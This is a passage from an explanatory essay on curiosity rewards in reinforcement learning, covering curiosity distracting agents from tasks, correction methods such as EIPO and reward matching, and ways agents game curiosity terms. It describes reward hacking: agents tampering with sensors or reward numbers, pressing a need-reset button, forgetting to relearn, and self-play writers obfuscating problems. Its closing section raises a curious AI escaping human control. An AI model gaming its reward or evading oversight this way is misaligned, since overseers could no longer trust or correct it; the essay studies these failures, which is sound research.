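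They compare this with bringing up children. Parents spend years arranging a child's surroundings so that most mistakes cause injuries the child can recover from, such as a broken arm rather than a broken neck. A designer can do the same for a robot by letting it practise in a simulator or in a flat with the stove disconnected. The robot then learns about doors and cupboards at little risk, but it does not learn how hot a working stove gets.

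## When curiosity competes with the task, and how to prevent it

A robot that practises in a flat with the stove disconnected is fairly safe, but it may still neglect the dishwasher. This can happen even if its curiosity term measures learning correctly and gives no reward for noise. The combined reward includes learning as well as the task, so the policy with the highest total reward may do the task badly or not at all.

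### A room worth staying in

Suppose the robot is in a study full of unfamiliar objects and learns something real at every step. Each step it stays there earns a curiosity bonus of 2, with β already included. Leaving earns 10 task points and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the two simplest plans compare as follows:

leave at once = 10

stay for ever = 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20

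Staying for n steps and then leaving is worth 20 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ. This grows with every extra step, so the robot never leaves.

Waiting one step lowers the value of the 10 points to 9, so any steady bonus above 1 point per step is enough to keep the robot in the study. At γ = 0.99, the robot is more patient and waiting lowers the value by only 0.1, so a smaller bonus is enough to distract it.

A steady bonus assumes that the robot always has more to learn in the study. Suppose the nth bonus is 2/√n, as with a visit count, so that the first four are 2, 1.41, 1.15 and 1. The robot stays for three steps, because each of those bonuses is worth more than the value it loses by waiting another step. At the fourth step it is indifferent, and after that it leaves. The 10 points arrive three steps late, so they are worth 7.29 at the start. The robot takes this loss only once if the count carries over to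 later episodes, but in every episode if the count resets. With γ = 0.99, the same fading bonus would keep the robot in the study for 399 steps, and the 10 points would be worth only 0.18 at the start.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a small grid with a similar distraction. A goal at the top gave the agent 1 point for every step it spent there. Red dots appeared in new places along the bottom corridor in each episode, so they never became familiar. Agents that received a Random Network Distillation bonus as well as the task reward did worse than agents that received only the task reward.

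*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) reports a milder case in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the smallest maze tested, agents could find the goal without a curiosity bonus, and those given one by the Intrinsic Curiosity Module ended up performing slightly worse than those without. The same bonus clearly helped in mazes of three and four rooms.

### Lowering the weight on curiosity

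The simplest remedy is to reduce β as training goes on, for example in a straight line:

β at training step i = starting β × (1 − i/I), and 0 from step I onwards

In the study with the steady bonus of 2, the robot does best by staying forever until β has fallen by half, which reduces the bonus to 1 per step. Below that, it does best by leaving at once.

Once β is zero, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the best policies are those that are best for the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called PIES that lowers the weight of an extra reward to zero for this reason. But if β reaches zero before the robot has found the door, the robot has to find it without the bonus, by random actions. If β falls too late, the robot has little training left to unlearn the habit of staying.

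Chen and colleagues found that, across Atari games, lowering the weight on curiosity during training worked better than keeping it constant. When they let the weight adjust itself, the balance moved towards the task reward over time in most games. In *Carnival*, it moved towards curiosity late in training and the score jumped, a shift that a schedule set in advance would not have included.

### One policy to explore and another to do the task

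A designer can also train two policies. The explorer collects experience and learns from both the curiosity reward and the task reward. The task policy learns from the same experience using only the task reward, and the designer deploys this second policy. Punjwani and Goldblum's explorer and student models divide the work similarly.

The curiosity term never enters the task policy's objective, so it can't change which task policy is best. The difficulty is that the task policy has to learn from actions chosen by a policy with different aims. In the study, an explorer that never leaves gives the task policy no record of the 10 points outside. One method, Decoupled-RND, therefore keeps the two policies close together:

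explorer's objective = task return + curiosity return − KL(task policy, explorer)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here measures how much the explorer's action probabilities differ from the task policy's. The penalty limits this difference, but it also limits how much the explorer can find that the task policy wouldn't have found.

### Curiosity without a loss of task reward

Chen and colleagues' own method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adds a condition to the combined reward:

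maximise task return + curiosity return

subject to task return = the best possible task return

A policy that exactly meets this condition gives up no task reward for curiosity. Among policies that are equally good at the task, the method favors the most curious.

To turn the condition into something an agent can train on, EIPO gives extra weight to the task reward:

training reward = (1 + α) × task reward + curiosity term

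In the study, leaving immediately is now worth 10 × (1 + α) and staying forever is still worth 20, so the robot leaves when α is above 1.

The method doesn't need the designer to know this threshold. It trains a second policy on the task reward alone and compares the task returns of the two:

new α = old α + step size × (task-only policy's task return − curious policy's task return)

Suppose α starts at 0, the step size is 0.01, and the task-only policy has learned to leave. The curious policy stays in the study and earns no task reward, so the gap is 10 points and α rises by 0.1 at each update. After eleven updates α is 1.1, and the best policy for the curious robot is to leave. Once it leaves, the gap closes and α stops rising. If the curious policy earns more task reward than the task-only one, α falls and curiosity counts for more.

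The two policies take turns collecting experience. While one collects, the other trains on that experience, and they switch when the objective stops improving. This avoids collecting separate data for each policy at every update, but the calculation is reliable only while the policies behave similarly. In the grid with the red dots, α fell for roughly the first half-million steps and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal.

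EIPO can't enforce its condition exactly because the best possible task return is unknown during training, so it uses the task-only policy's return instead. If neither policy has found the door of the study, both have a task return of zero, so α doesn't change and the curious policy can keep exploring. This is useful early on, but the method can't correct a distraction until one of the policies has achieved a higher task return.

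Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with Random Network Distillation on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated that the ordinary bonus had a 0.49 probability of beating an agent with task reward only. This fits Ali Taïga and colleagues' finding that such bonuses help in some games and hurt in others. EIPO had an estimated probability of 0.65 of beating the task-only agent and 0.59 of beating a bonus with a falling weight.

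An average over all games could hide losses in the few games where exploration is hard. The next table therefore gives average scores relative to the task-only agent for only the games in which the ordinary bonus beat that agent.

| Method | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random Network Distillation, fixed weight | 384.6 | 85.6 to 756.7 |
| The same, with rescaled task reward | 427.1 | 86.5 to 851.5 |
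| Falling weight | 383.8 | 84.2 to 753.2 |
| Decoupled-RND | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| EIPO | 435.6 | 109.5 to 874.9 |

EIPO kept the benefit of curiosity in these games, but the intervals are too wide to rank it above the other methods that did well. Decoupled-RND lost almost all of it, but Chen and colleagues had adapted that method to their own set-up, so its result is weaker evidence against separate policies in general. EIPO's gains were also less consistent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, perhaps because EIPO's settings suited the other bonus.

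### Shaping with a potential

The remedies so far change how much curiosity counts. Potential-based shaping instead changes the form of the bonus so that it cannot alter the best policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 for the extra rewards that designers add to a task reward as hints. As an example of such hints going wrong, Forbes and colleagues cite a bicycle-riding agent that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward without ever arriving.

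The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state. It works somewhat like height on a hill, since the agent gains reward by going up and loses it by coming down:

shaping reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Over an episode of N steps, with each reward discounted in the usual way, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

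The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). The term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, provided the potentials are bounded, and it is zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. That leaves only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy and doesn't change how they rank.

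A potential can reproduce the steady bonus in the study. Let Φ be −20 in the study and 0 once the episode has ended. Staying then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 per step, as before. Leaving gives a shaping reward of 0 + 20 = 20 on top of the 10 task points:

stay for ever = 20

leave at once = 10 + 20 = 30

Without any bonus, these plans would be worth 0 and 10. Shaping raises both by 20, so leaving is still better by 10 points.

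The guarantee may fail if an episode can end in different states, for example at a time limit. The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) then depends on where the agent finishes, so the agent might head for a state with a high potential just before time runs out. The usual fix is to set the potential to zero at the last step, whatever the state.

Choosing a useful potential is harder. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best return available from each state, and this sped up learning in a grid world. But a designer who already knew those returns would have little need to train the robot. An ordinary potential also depends only on the state, while most curiosity terms depend on what the agent has done before. For example, the study is the same state on the robot's first and third visits, but a bonus based on visit counts falls from 2 to 1.15.

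### Paying the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended shaping to rewards that depend on the agent's history. The later paper by Forbes and colleagues, with Villalobos-Arias, develops the method further. The agent receives its curiosity bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, and then has to pay them all back:

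last curiosity payment = −Σ bonus/γᵏ

Here k is the number of steps between each bonus and the end of the episode. Dividing by γᵏ enlarges the deduction at the end so that it exactly cancels the earlier bonus after discounting.

Suppose the robot collects three bonuses of 2 in the study and leaves on the fourth step. On leaving, it loses 2/0.9³ + 2/0.9² + 2/0.9 = 7.43, so it receives 2.57 instead of 10. Discounted to the first step, the bonuses are worth 5.42 and the final reward 1.87, a total of 7.29. This is the same as leaving three steps late with no bonuses. Leaving at once is worth 10, so it is again the best policy.

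The program only has to record the bonuses and subtract them at the end, so the designer doesn't have to find a potential. The proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Forbes and colleagues say this assumption holds for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Random Network Distillation but not for most forms of empowerment, which are defined by what the agent could do next.

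The method also works only if every episode ends. A robot that could stay in the study forever would never receive the final penalty that cancels its bonuses, so the designer would have to set a time limit. Even then, the penalty can be very large. At γ = 0.9, 99 bonuses of 2 points lead to a final penalty of about 680,000 points, although discounting makes it worth just under 20 points at the start. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 341 points.

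A large penalty at the end may teach the agent that the last part of an episode is bad, even if that is where the goal is. The guarantee implies only that the best policy doesn't make this mistake. To reduce this problem, Forbes and colleagues subtract the average recent bonus from each bonus, so that a typical bonus and a typical penalty both count as zero.

A more general version, Generalized Reward Matching, lets the designer choose when the agent repays each bonus. The curiosity payment at step t is

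bonus at t − Σ (share of earlier bonus i due at t) × bonus i/γᵗ⁻ⁱ

The sum includes the bonus from step t itself. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no repayment can come before its bonus. The robot could repay each bonus ten steps later, for example. Forbes and colleagues prove that every such correction preserves the best policies. They also report that corrected bonuses kept agents from settling on worse policies in two small environments, and that agents learned faster with some corrected versions than with the original bonus.

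### How bonuses change behaviour in MiniGrid

*Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) examined both how agents play and how much they score when they receive a bonus. It compared three kinds of bonus in MiniGrid. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) identifies these as count-based, maximum-entropy and curiosity bonuses. The tasks included DoorKey, in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

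The bonuses raised the agents' rewards early in training but also changed how they played. Generalized Reward Matching reduced reward hacking in some scenarios but not all. The study is evidence that the problem also occurs outside rooms built to demonstrate it. The correction's partial success is compatible with its proof, which identifies the best policies but doesn't show that an agent will find one.

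### When a bonus can't change the best policy

Some tasks need no correction, as *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) proves for a memory task called TinyReproduce. The agent sees ten symbols in a fixed order and then has to repeat them in reverse, and its first mistake ends the episode.

Suppose the bonus is never negative and depends only on what the agent has observed so far. The agent's actions don't affect what it sees, except that a mistake ends the episode early. An agent that gets seven symbols right therefore sees everything it would have seen if it had gotten only five right, so it collects at least as much bonus and earns more task reward. Repeating all ten symbols maximizes both, so the bonus doesn't change which policies are best, however large β is.

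If the agent receives its task reward only at the end, γ must also not be below 0.9. Otherwise, nine tenths of the reward now would be worth more than the full reward one step later, and the agent would do better to make a deliberate mistake on the last symbol. The experiments used a γ above 0.9. Two bonuses changed the success rate by less than 0.08 in either direction.

The same reasoning applies to any task where a policy that is best for the task also earns as much bonus as any other. The study doesn't meet this condition because doing the task ends the bonuses. *ExTra*'s rule of rewarding novelty only in correct answers is also meant to align the two rewards.

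### Does the correction remove useful exploration?

A correction that preserves the best policy may also remove some of the exploration the designer wanted. In an extreme case, Generalized Reward Matching can subtract each bonus in the same step that the agent earns it, leaving a curiosity reward of zero at every step. This still meets every condition of the proof that the best policy is preserved, so the proof alone doesn't show that a corrected bonus is useful.

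Forbes and colleagues reply that timing matters while an agent is still learning. An agent that opens a cupboard gets a bonus immediately, but the deduction that offsets it may come hundreds of steps later, and the agent takes a long time to connect the two. The researchers deliberately make this delay long so that the bonus can guide the agent early in training and lose its influence as the agent learns the true value of its actions.

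This correction works well for a weak learner. An agent that predicts well would soon learn that the bonuses add up to zero, and would stop pursuing them. If it also plans well enough to find the task reward without them, it loses little. The correction is riskier for an agent that has learned to expect the repayment but hasn't found any task reward, because it then has no reason to explore.

Malegaonkar and colleagues' experiments show why exploration during training matters even when the best policy is unchanged. In their task MysteryPath, an agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it has to try squares and remember which were safe. Reaching the goal earns 1 point. They tested two bonuses: E3B, which pays at every step according to how much the present observation differs from earlier ones in the episode, and NovelD, which pays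 only on first visits. These are the success rates for one type of memory network, RetNet:

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Goal, with a small penalty for stepping off the path | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Goal, with a tiny reward for revisiting known squares | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Goal, with a reward for progress along the path | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

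The penalty is 1/128 of a point in an episode of at most 128 steps, so an agent that reaches the goal after several falls still does better than one that never tries. But without a bonus, every type of network learned to stay on squares already found to be safe and never reached the goal. NovelD solved the problem with a bonus only about a third as large per step as the penalty, which was enough to get the agent moving again.

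In the version of the study that rewards revisiting squares, collecting that reward forever is worth at most 0.16 points, compared with 1 for the goal. Agents without a bonus were distracted anyway. A designer who checked only which policy was best would have expected no trouble from either the penalty or this reward.

The last row shows the opposite risk. When the agent already learned to follow the path from the task reward, E3B lowered the success rate from 0.75 to 0.61. NovelD did no harm, perhaps because its bonus was about a tenth as large per step. A policy-preserving correction makes most sense here, where the agent can learn the task without much help and the bonus mainly interferes. When task reward is hard to find, it is safer to leave the bonus uncorrected at first and lower β after the agent has begun to succeed. EIPO is designed to detect that moment automatically.

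None of these remedies helps if the designer wants the robot to learn things that its present task doesn't reward. If the objects in the study will be useful for next month's chores, leaving at once for 10 points isn't really the best policy. The designer's mistake was to give no reward for learning about those objects, and a correction that preserves the policy doesn't fix that.

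## How a curiosity term can be gamed

Designers add a curiosity term because they want the agent to understand its surroundings. The agent games the term if it collects the reward without gaining that understanding. A reward for surprise is easy to game because a robot can earn it with a television remote or, as Viteri and colleagues showed, from random events whose odds it already knows. A robot that learns real things in the study while the dishes pile up is a different problem, because it gains the understanding the designer wanted but neglects too much of its other work.

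The robot can still cheat when its curiosity reward gives nothing for noise. It can make data that is easy to learn from, such as puzzles whose answers are close at hand. It can alter its sensors or the numbers from which its program calculates the reward. It can also damage its own memory or world model so that the model has room to improve again. Researchers have directly observed only the tampering with sensors or reward calculations, and the rewards in those cases were partly for curiosity and partly for other needs. They have seen something close to making easy data in language models that write their own training problems. So far, there are only arguments that an agent might damage its memory or model for reward.

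### A machine that encrypts and then reveals

On 3 October 2009, Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, reported his claim that science and art both distill the essence of things and so compress them further. According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber also proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral goal to give an AI.

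Yudkowsky recalls answering, during a Q&A, that science does improve compression, but that an AI could improve it far more by building a machine that encrypts a regular stream of 1s and 0s with a secret key and then reveals the key.

Suppose the machine encrypts a million 1s with a 256-bit key. The output looks like a million coin tosses, so the robot needs a million bits to record it. Once the machine displays the key, the robot can shorten its record to the key, a short decryption program and the instruction "a million 1s". This earns it almost a million points, compared with about 90 for finding the rule behind the blinking smoke alarm. The robot then has the machine pick a new key and starts again.

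The formula is working correctly, because the robot can now explain its record better than before. But the robot has only learned a key that a machine just picked at random, and the next key will be equally useless.

It is hard to rule this out by definition, because in Schmidhuber's theory agents are rewarded for creating patterns as well as for finding them. Schmidhuber describes artists as people who make data with new regularities, and recalls how rewarding it was to find, after hundreds of failed attempts, the simple geometry that made two drawings possible. The encryption machine also makes data with a hidden regularity, with much less effort. Compression progress is measured in bits saved, so a drawing and a decrypted message earn the same reward per bit.

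Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against an AI whose only goal is compression. If the reward has other terms, using the encryption machine takes time away from the task, and a designer can cap the curiosity term. The agent also has to discover the trick, which is unlikely through trial and error but might happen if it can calculate the reward of an imagined plan.

### A thousand-bit seed

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks) describes a version of the trick by Steve Rayhawk that uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short random number (the seed) into a longer sequence that looks random. Suppose a seed of 1,000 bits generates a sequence of 2,000 bits. A robot that doesn't know the seed can find no pattern and has to store all 2,000 bits. If it then looks up the seed, it can store the seed and the generator's short code instead,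 which saves about 1,000 bits. The robot is rewarded for this saving, and a longer seed saves more, so it can make the reward as large as it likes.

The trick doesn't work if computing time is unlimited. Before it looks up the seed, the robot can write a program that tries every possible seed, keeps the one whose output matches the first 1,000 or so digits, and uses it to produce the rest. This program contains only those digits and a few instructions, so it is about 1,000 bits long. Looking up the seed then saves nothing more, because the record has already shrunk to about 1,000 bits.

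No real robot could run that program. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible seeds, and a computer testing a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ by now. As Looks points out, compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power. For them, the seed is worth its full 1,000 bits.

Penalizing computing time doesn't help either. One of Schmidhuber's measures adds 1 bit to a program's complexity each time its running time doubles. Looks calculates that the search would then have a complexity of about 1,010 bits and the seed about 1,000, so looking up the seed would earn only 10. But this leaves out the 1,000 digits that the search program has to contain, which bring its complexity to about 2,010 bits. That is no less than storing the whole sequence, so the seed is again worth about 1,000.

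Even with unlimited computing time, a robot can game some measures of learning. Suppose it has a press that stamps trick coins, each two-headed or two-tailed at random. The first toss of each coin reveals its type and earns 1 bit of information gain, even for a perfect reasoner, so the robot could keep earning reward by stamping and tossing new coins. The reward stops only if the designer treats each coin's type as a passing detail rather than a fact about how the flat works, and someone has to make that distinction for everything the robot can produce.

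### Paying only for what matters

Moshe Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that pseudorandom sequences would get a weight of zero and books and pictures of faces would get more. On his account, people seem to do something similar. They find faces and relationships interesting from the start, and even music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience.

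Looks concedes that the weighted principle is less elegant. It also removes one of the main reasons for using curiosity, which is that nobody has to know in advance what will be useful. A robot with these weights gets no reward for noticing a rhythm in the pipes that means a leak, unless someone gave pipes a weight. The reward would also fail Oudeyer and Kaplan's rewiring test, because its formula has to specify which signals are faces. The weights also don't fully stop the trick, since a program could draw a thousand different faces from one random seed.

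A related failure occurs in self-play for language models, where one model writes problems and another, the solver, trains on them. Most methods reward the writer based on how often the solver succeeds, as a rough measure of whether a problem is neither too easy nor too hard. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that the writer eventually exploits this reward by producing artificially complex problems that don't help the solver learn, and the solver stops improving.

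This differs slightly from Yudkowsky's machine because a success rate is only a proxy for learning. A reward for measured improvement might have held up better. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a writer can also get its highest reward by obfuscating code so well that the solver can't understand it, which is like encrypting the data and never revealing the key.

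*CompassPlay* (2026) offers a possible remedy, which is to reward a problem if training on it would change the solver in much the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. A puzzle that teaches nothing relevant should then receive little reward. But someone has to choose the reference problems, just as someone has to choose Looks's weights.

### Does past progress predict future progress?

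An agent that chooses its own data has to guess which data are worth studying before it studies them. A natural guess is that it will keep learning from whatever it has just learned from. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, work out when this guess is justified.

They imagine giving a compressor more and more time to work on one record. Now and then it makes a breakthrough and the shortest known description gets shorter. What matters is the stagnation length, the distance since the last breakthrough, measured in bits of added complexity in the compressor's model of the data. Leaving out a correction that depends on the length of the record,

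chance of another breakthrough ≈ 2^(−stagnation length)

After a stagnation of 10 bits the chance is about 1 in 1,000, and after 20 bits about 1 in a million. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. The result suggests that the size of the latest improvement, which many practical systems mainly rely on, is the wrong measure.

The odds of another breakthrough also depend on where the records come from. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare random strings, where shorter strings are more likely, with the output of random programs, where shorter programs are more likely. If a better model could still explain about 100 bits of the description, another breakthrough is roughly 100 times as likely with random programs as with random strings, and the expected saving is roughly 2,500 times as large. If long running times also make a record less likely, the theory predicts almost no further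 progress.

The proofs involve running times so long that no physical computer could reach them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran about 2.5 billion small programs in three simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. In these runs too, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. The penalty for long running times did less damage than in the theory.

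This advice is sensible for choosing among things the agent finds, but it doesn't stop the agent from making its own source of breakthroughs. The encryption machine produces a breakthrough whenever it reveals a key, so the last one is always recent, and a robot that followed the rule would keep going back to it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect subjects such as biology and the weather to reward study for much longer than the formula implies, because each discovery there uncovers new puzzles. A robot that applied the rule strictly might give up on biology during a long period without discoveries and study ciphers instead.

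### A button that satisfies every need

An agent can also game a curiosity term by tampering with its own sensor readings. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors, which the agent can program to show it anything. They compare how ideal agents, which have unlimited computing power, would use the box. An agent that seeks reward has it display the highest possible reward. An agent that seeks correct predictions has it display a predictable sequence, which has the same effect as staying in a dark room where nothing unexpected happens. An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn about the world from readings it wrote itself.

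That is an advantage of curiosity over other goals, though Ring and Orseau argue for it without fully proving it. The ideal agent judges its knowledge from its whole history of observations. A robot is more vulnerable because its program stores a curiosity score as a number in memory, and the robot may find a way to change that number.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer gave learning agents that kind of access. The main task was DoorKey, the small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The agent had three needs, which were to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. The need to see new views represented curiosity. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. As in Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward, the agent earned points by lowering its drive, which here was the sum of the squared needs. Metoyer then added a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing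 it at the start earned 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 points. A third of those points were for satisfying curiosity, although the agent had seen nothing new.

The agent can't earn much more than that from the button. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, each is back at 0.1 after 16 steps. The agent loses 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 points from this growth, and another press only returns them. The agent can't get more than 0.75 points from its needs in one episode, however often it presses. It earns nearly a full point for reaching the goal quickly, so the best plan is to press once or twice and then do the task. Metoyer checked 200 grid layouts and found that every one had a plan of this sort worth at least 1.46 points after discounting.

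Across four settings, agents with the button learned DoorKey in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, with a key, a locked door and a ball, agents learned in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. These results suggest that the reward is not safe, though a designer might conclude that it is. The next table gives the results for one setting of DoorKey, including versions in which each press carried a penalty.

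| What the agent received | Runs that learned DoorKey |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, no button | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with a free button | 1 of 20 |
| With a button costing 0.01 per press | 3 of 20 |
| With a button costing 0.1 per press | 20 of 20 |
| With a button costing 1 per press | 20 of 20 |

The needs helped the agent a great deal until it could satisfy them by itself, and then it did worse than with no extra reward. A small penalty for pressing got it back to doing the task. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing despite a penalty of 0.1 and fail. The experiments didn't support 9 of the 23 hypotheses written down in advance, including this one.

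Late in training, agents in the table's free-button setting pressed the button on about 6% of steps, less often than the 14% expected from purely random behaviour. They had never learned the task and still acted almost at random. Metoyer suggests that random pressing already collects most of the 0.75 points, and that these frequent small rewards mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

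Some agents without a button found another exploit in DoorKey. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved the need to grasp but left the other two needs unmet. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents did this, though it earned them much less than solving the task would have. In the second task, agents tried the same thing early in training and then stopped.

An analysis of the best policy can show that an agent gains nothing by cheating and still fail to predict what a learning agent does. Ring and Orseau's argument about knowledge-seekers is of this kind, and Metoyer's results are a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

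### Searching for a reward that resists

If the rewards people design have loopholes, an automated search might still find a reward without any. Metoyer's search in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* could test this, and it produced a reward that helped on a new task. Each candidate reward treated seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing them as needs. For each need, three numbers set how much it counted, how far one event relieved it, and how fast it came back. Metoyer compared 240 candidates in 1,560 training runs. Half the candidates were drawn at random, and half were proposed by a program that moved towards the better ones.

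Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the chosen reward and a reset button they could press freely. Without the button, agents succeeded in 83% of training episodes and learned the task in all 20 runs. With it, they succeeded in 14% and learned the task in only 4 of 20 runs. Agents with no extra reward had succeeded in 29%, though in separate runs. At the start, about a fifth of the reward from pressing the button came from the need to see new views.

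The button wasn't there during the search, so the search couldn't select for rewards that would withstand it. Metoyer recommends including every exploit that a designer can foresee, which would help with reset buttons but not with exploits that nobody has thought of.

Both studies used small grids, one learning algorithm and a button that was always within reach, and curiosity was only part of the reward. They show how easily a learner fails when it can satisfy its own needs, but they don't measure how often an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus would tamper with that bonus.

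### Forgetting in order to learn again

A robot could also earn a curiosity reward twice for the same discovery. Suppose it learns how a cupboard door swings, and earns 0.6 points for learning progress as its prediction error falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If it could scramble that part of its world model, the error would go back to 0.8, and the robot could earn another 0.6 points by watching the door again.

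Whether the robot gains reward by forgetting and relearning depends on whether the program penalizes forgetting. If the program subtracts 0.6 points when the model gets worse, the loss and the later gain cancel out without discounting. With γ = 0.9 and one step between them, the robot loses 0.06 points overall, because the loss comes first and the gain is discounted. If the program counts only improvements, each cycle earns 0.6 points and the robot can repeat it forever.

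Other measures never go below zero, so they don't have this protection. A robot that erases a tally of 100 visits raises its next bonus from 0.1 to 1. If it resets its belief about the trick coin to even odds, the next toss earns 1 bit of information gain again. Designers who use per-episode novelty bonuses already clear the agent's memory between episodes.

Schmidhuber's proposal gives some protection, because the program tests the old and new compressors on the same stored history. A robot that damages its compressor gets a worse score on data it has already seen, so its reward is negative if the reward is simply the improvement in score. But Schmidhuber lets the designer calculate the reward from the two scores in other ways, and a formula that ignores losses would reward the robot for repairing the damage. The protection also fails if the robot can delete its history. A designer could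 also compare each new model with the best earlier one, so that relearning earns nothing, but would have to store the earlier models where the robot can't reach them.

A robot might collect extra reward by forgetting, without planning to. Neural networks often get worse at old material while they train on new material. If the reward counts learning but doesn't penalize forgetting, the robot could fall into a cycle of studying the kitchen while forgetting the bedroom, then studying the bedroom while forgetting the kitchen.

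Agents failed with Metoyer's button, but nobody has yet shown an agent learning to forget in order to earn reward. Metoyer lists this case, a novelty reward based on a memory the agent can reset, as an open question. The experiment would be simple, needing only the same grids and a button that clears the list of views already seen.

### Rewards that depend on what the agent knows

Most reward functions depend only on what an agent does and what happens as a result. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" and points out that curiosity rewards are unusual because they also depend on what is going on inside the agent. For example, if two robots open the same cupboard with the same movement, but one of them looked inside yesterday, only the other robot earns a curiosity reward, because it doesn't know what is in the cupboard.

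Byrnes's main worry about behaviour-based rewards is that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, so an agent can learn to lie where nobody will notice. A curiosity reward is harder to game this way because the robot can't earn it by pretending to be interested. If opening the cupboard doesn't change the robot's predictions, a good measure of learning gives no reward, even if the robot looks curious to an observer.

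Because a curiosity reward depends on what the agent doesn't know, it can be gamed in ways that a task reward can't. A robot can earn more curiosity reward by forgetting what is in a cupboard and learning it again, whereas forgetting that it cleaned the kitchen earns it nothing extra if the reward is based on the state of the kitchen. An encrypted sequence also earns reward only because of what the robot doesn't know. An agent partly controls what it doesn't know through what it looks at, what it makes and perhaps what it remembers, and it can use each of these to raise its reward. A person watching the robot would have trouble noticing, since relearning what is in a cupboard looks much like learning it for the first time.

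Curiosity is therefore probably harder to game for an agent that can't alter its memory or build its own puzzles. A designer can make gaming harder by keeping the history, the world model and the reward calculation where the robot can't change them. It would also help to test the robot on questions that play no part in calculating the curiosity reward, such as what is behind each door or what happens when someone turns a particular tap. If the robot has earned thousands of points since the last test but answers no better, it has been learning about something other than the flat.

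## Whether a highly capable AI should be curious

Even if nobody could game a curiosity term, it would still be unclear whether curiosity is a good goal for an AI much more capable than people. Some people hope that such an AI would protect humanity because it found humanity interesting. Others think curiosity would give it one more reason to escape human control.

### The hopeful argument

Elon Musk has made the best-known case for a curious AI. When he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said it would build an artificial general intelligence "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023). He also offered this as a safety plan, expecting a "maximally curious" AI to favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose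 morality to use. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes these remarks and argues against them in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023).

Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI has to exist and be curious to understand the universe. If it is curious about everything, it will want to know where humanity is heading, and it can find out only if humanity continues. Eliminating people might free enough material for a few more identical robots, but the AI would lose everything it could have learned from humanity's future. It should therefore keep people and want them to prosper. Musk said these were probabilities, not certainties, and that he didn't expect people to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are.

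In a video that circulated in early 2026, Elon Musk says that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI", according to The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*. But in an interview published on 1 December 2026, he also wanted to give AI American values such as freedom of thought, according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his earlier worry about whose morality to program, and it suggests that he doesn't expect curiosity to be enough by itself.

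Another version of the argument starts from the reward. An AI that wants to learn quickly benefits from complex systems it can't yet predict. Living things fit that description better than rocks, and intelligent ones fit it better still, so the AI has a reason to create such systems and avoid destroying them. The person who proposed this version added that it doesn't make the AI safe. The AI might be curious about what happens when it pokes people, or it might destroy them before noticing how interesting they were.

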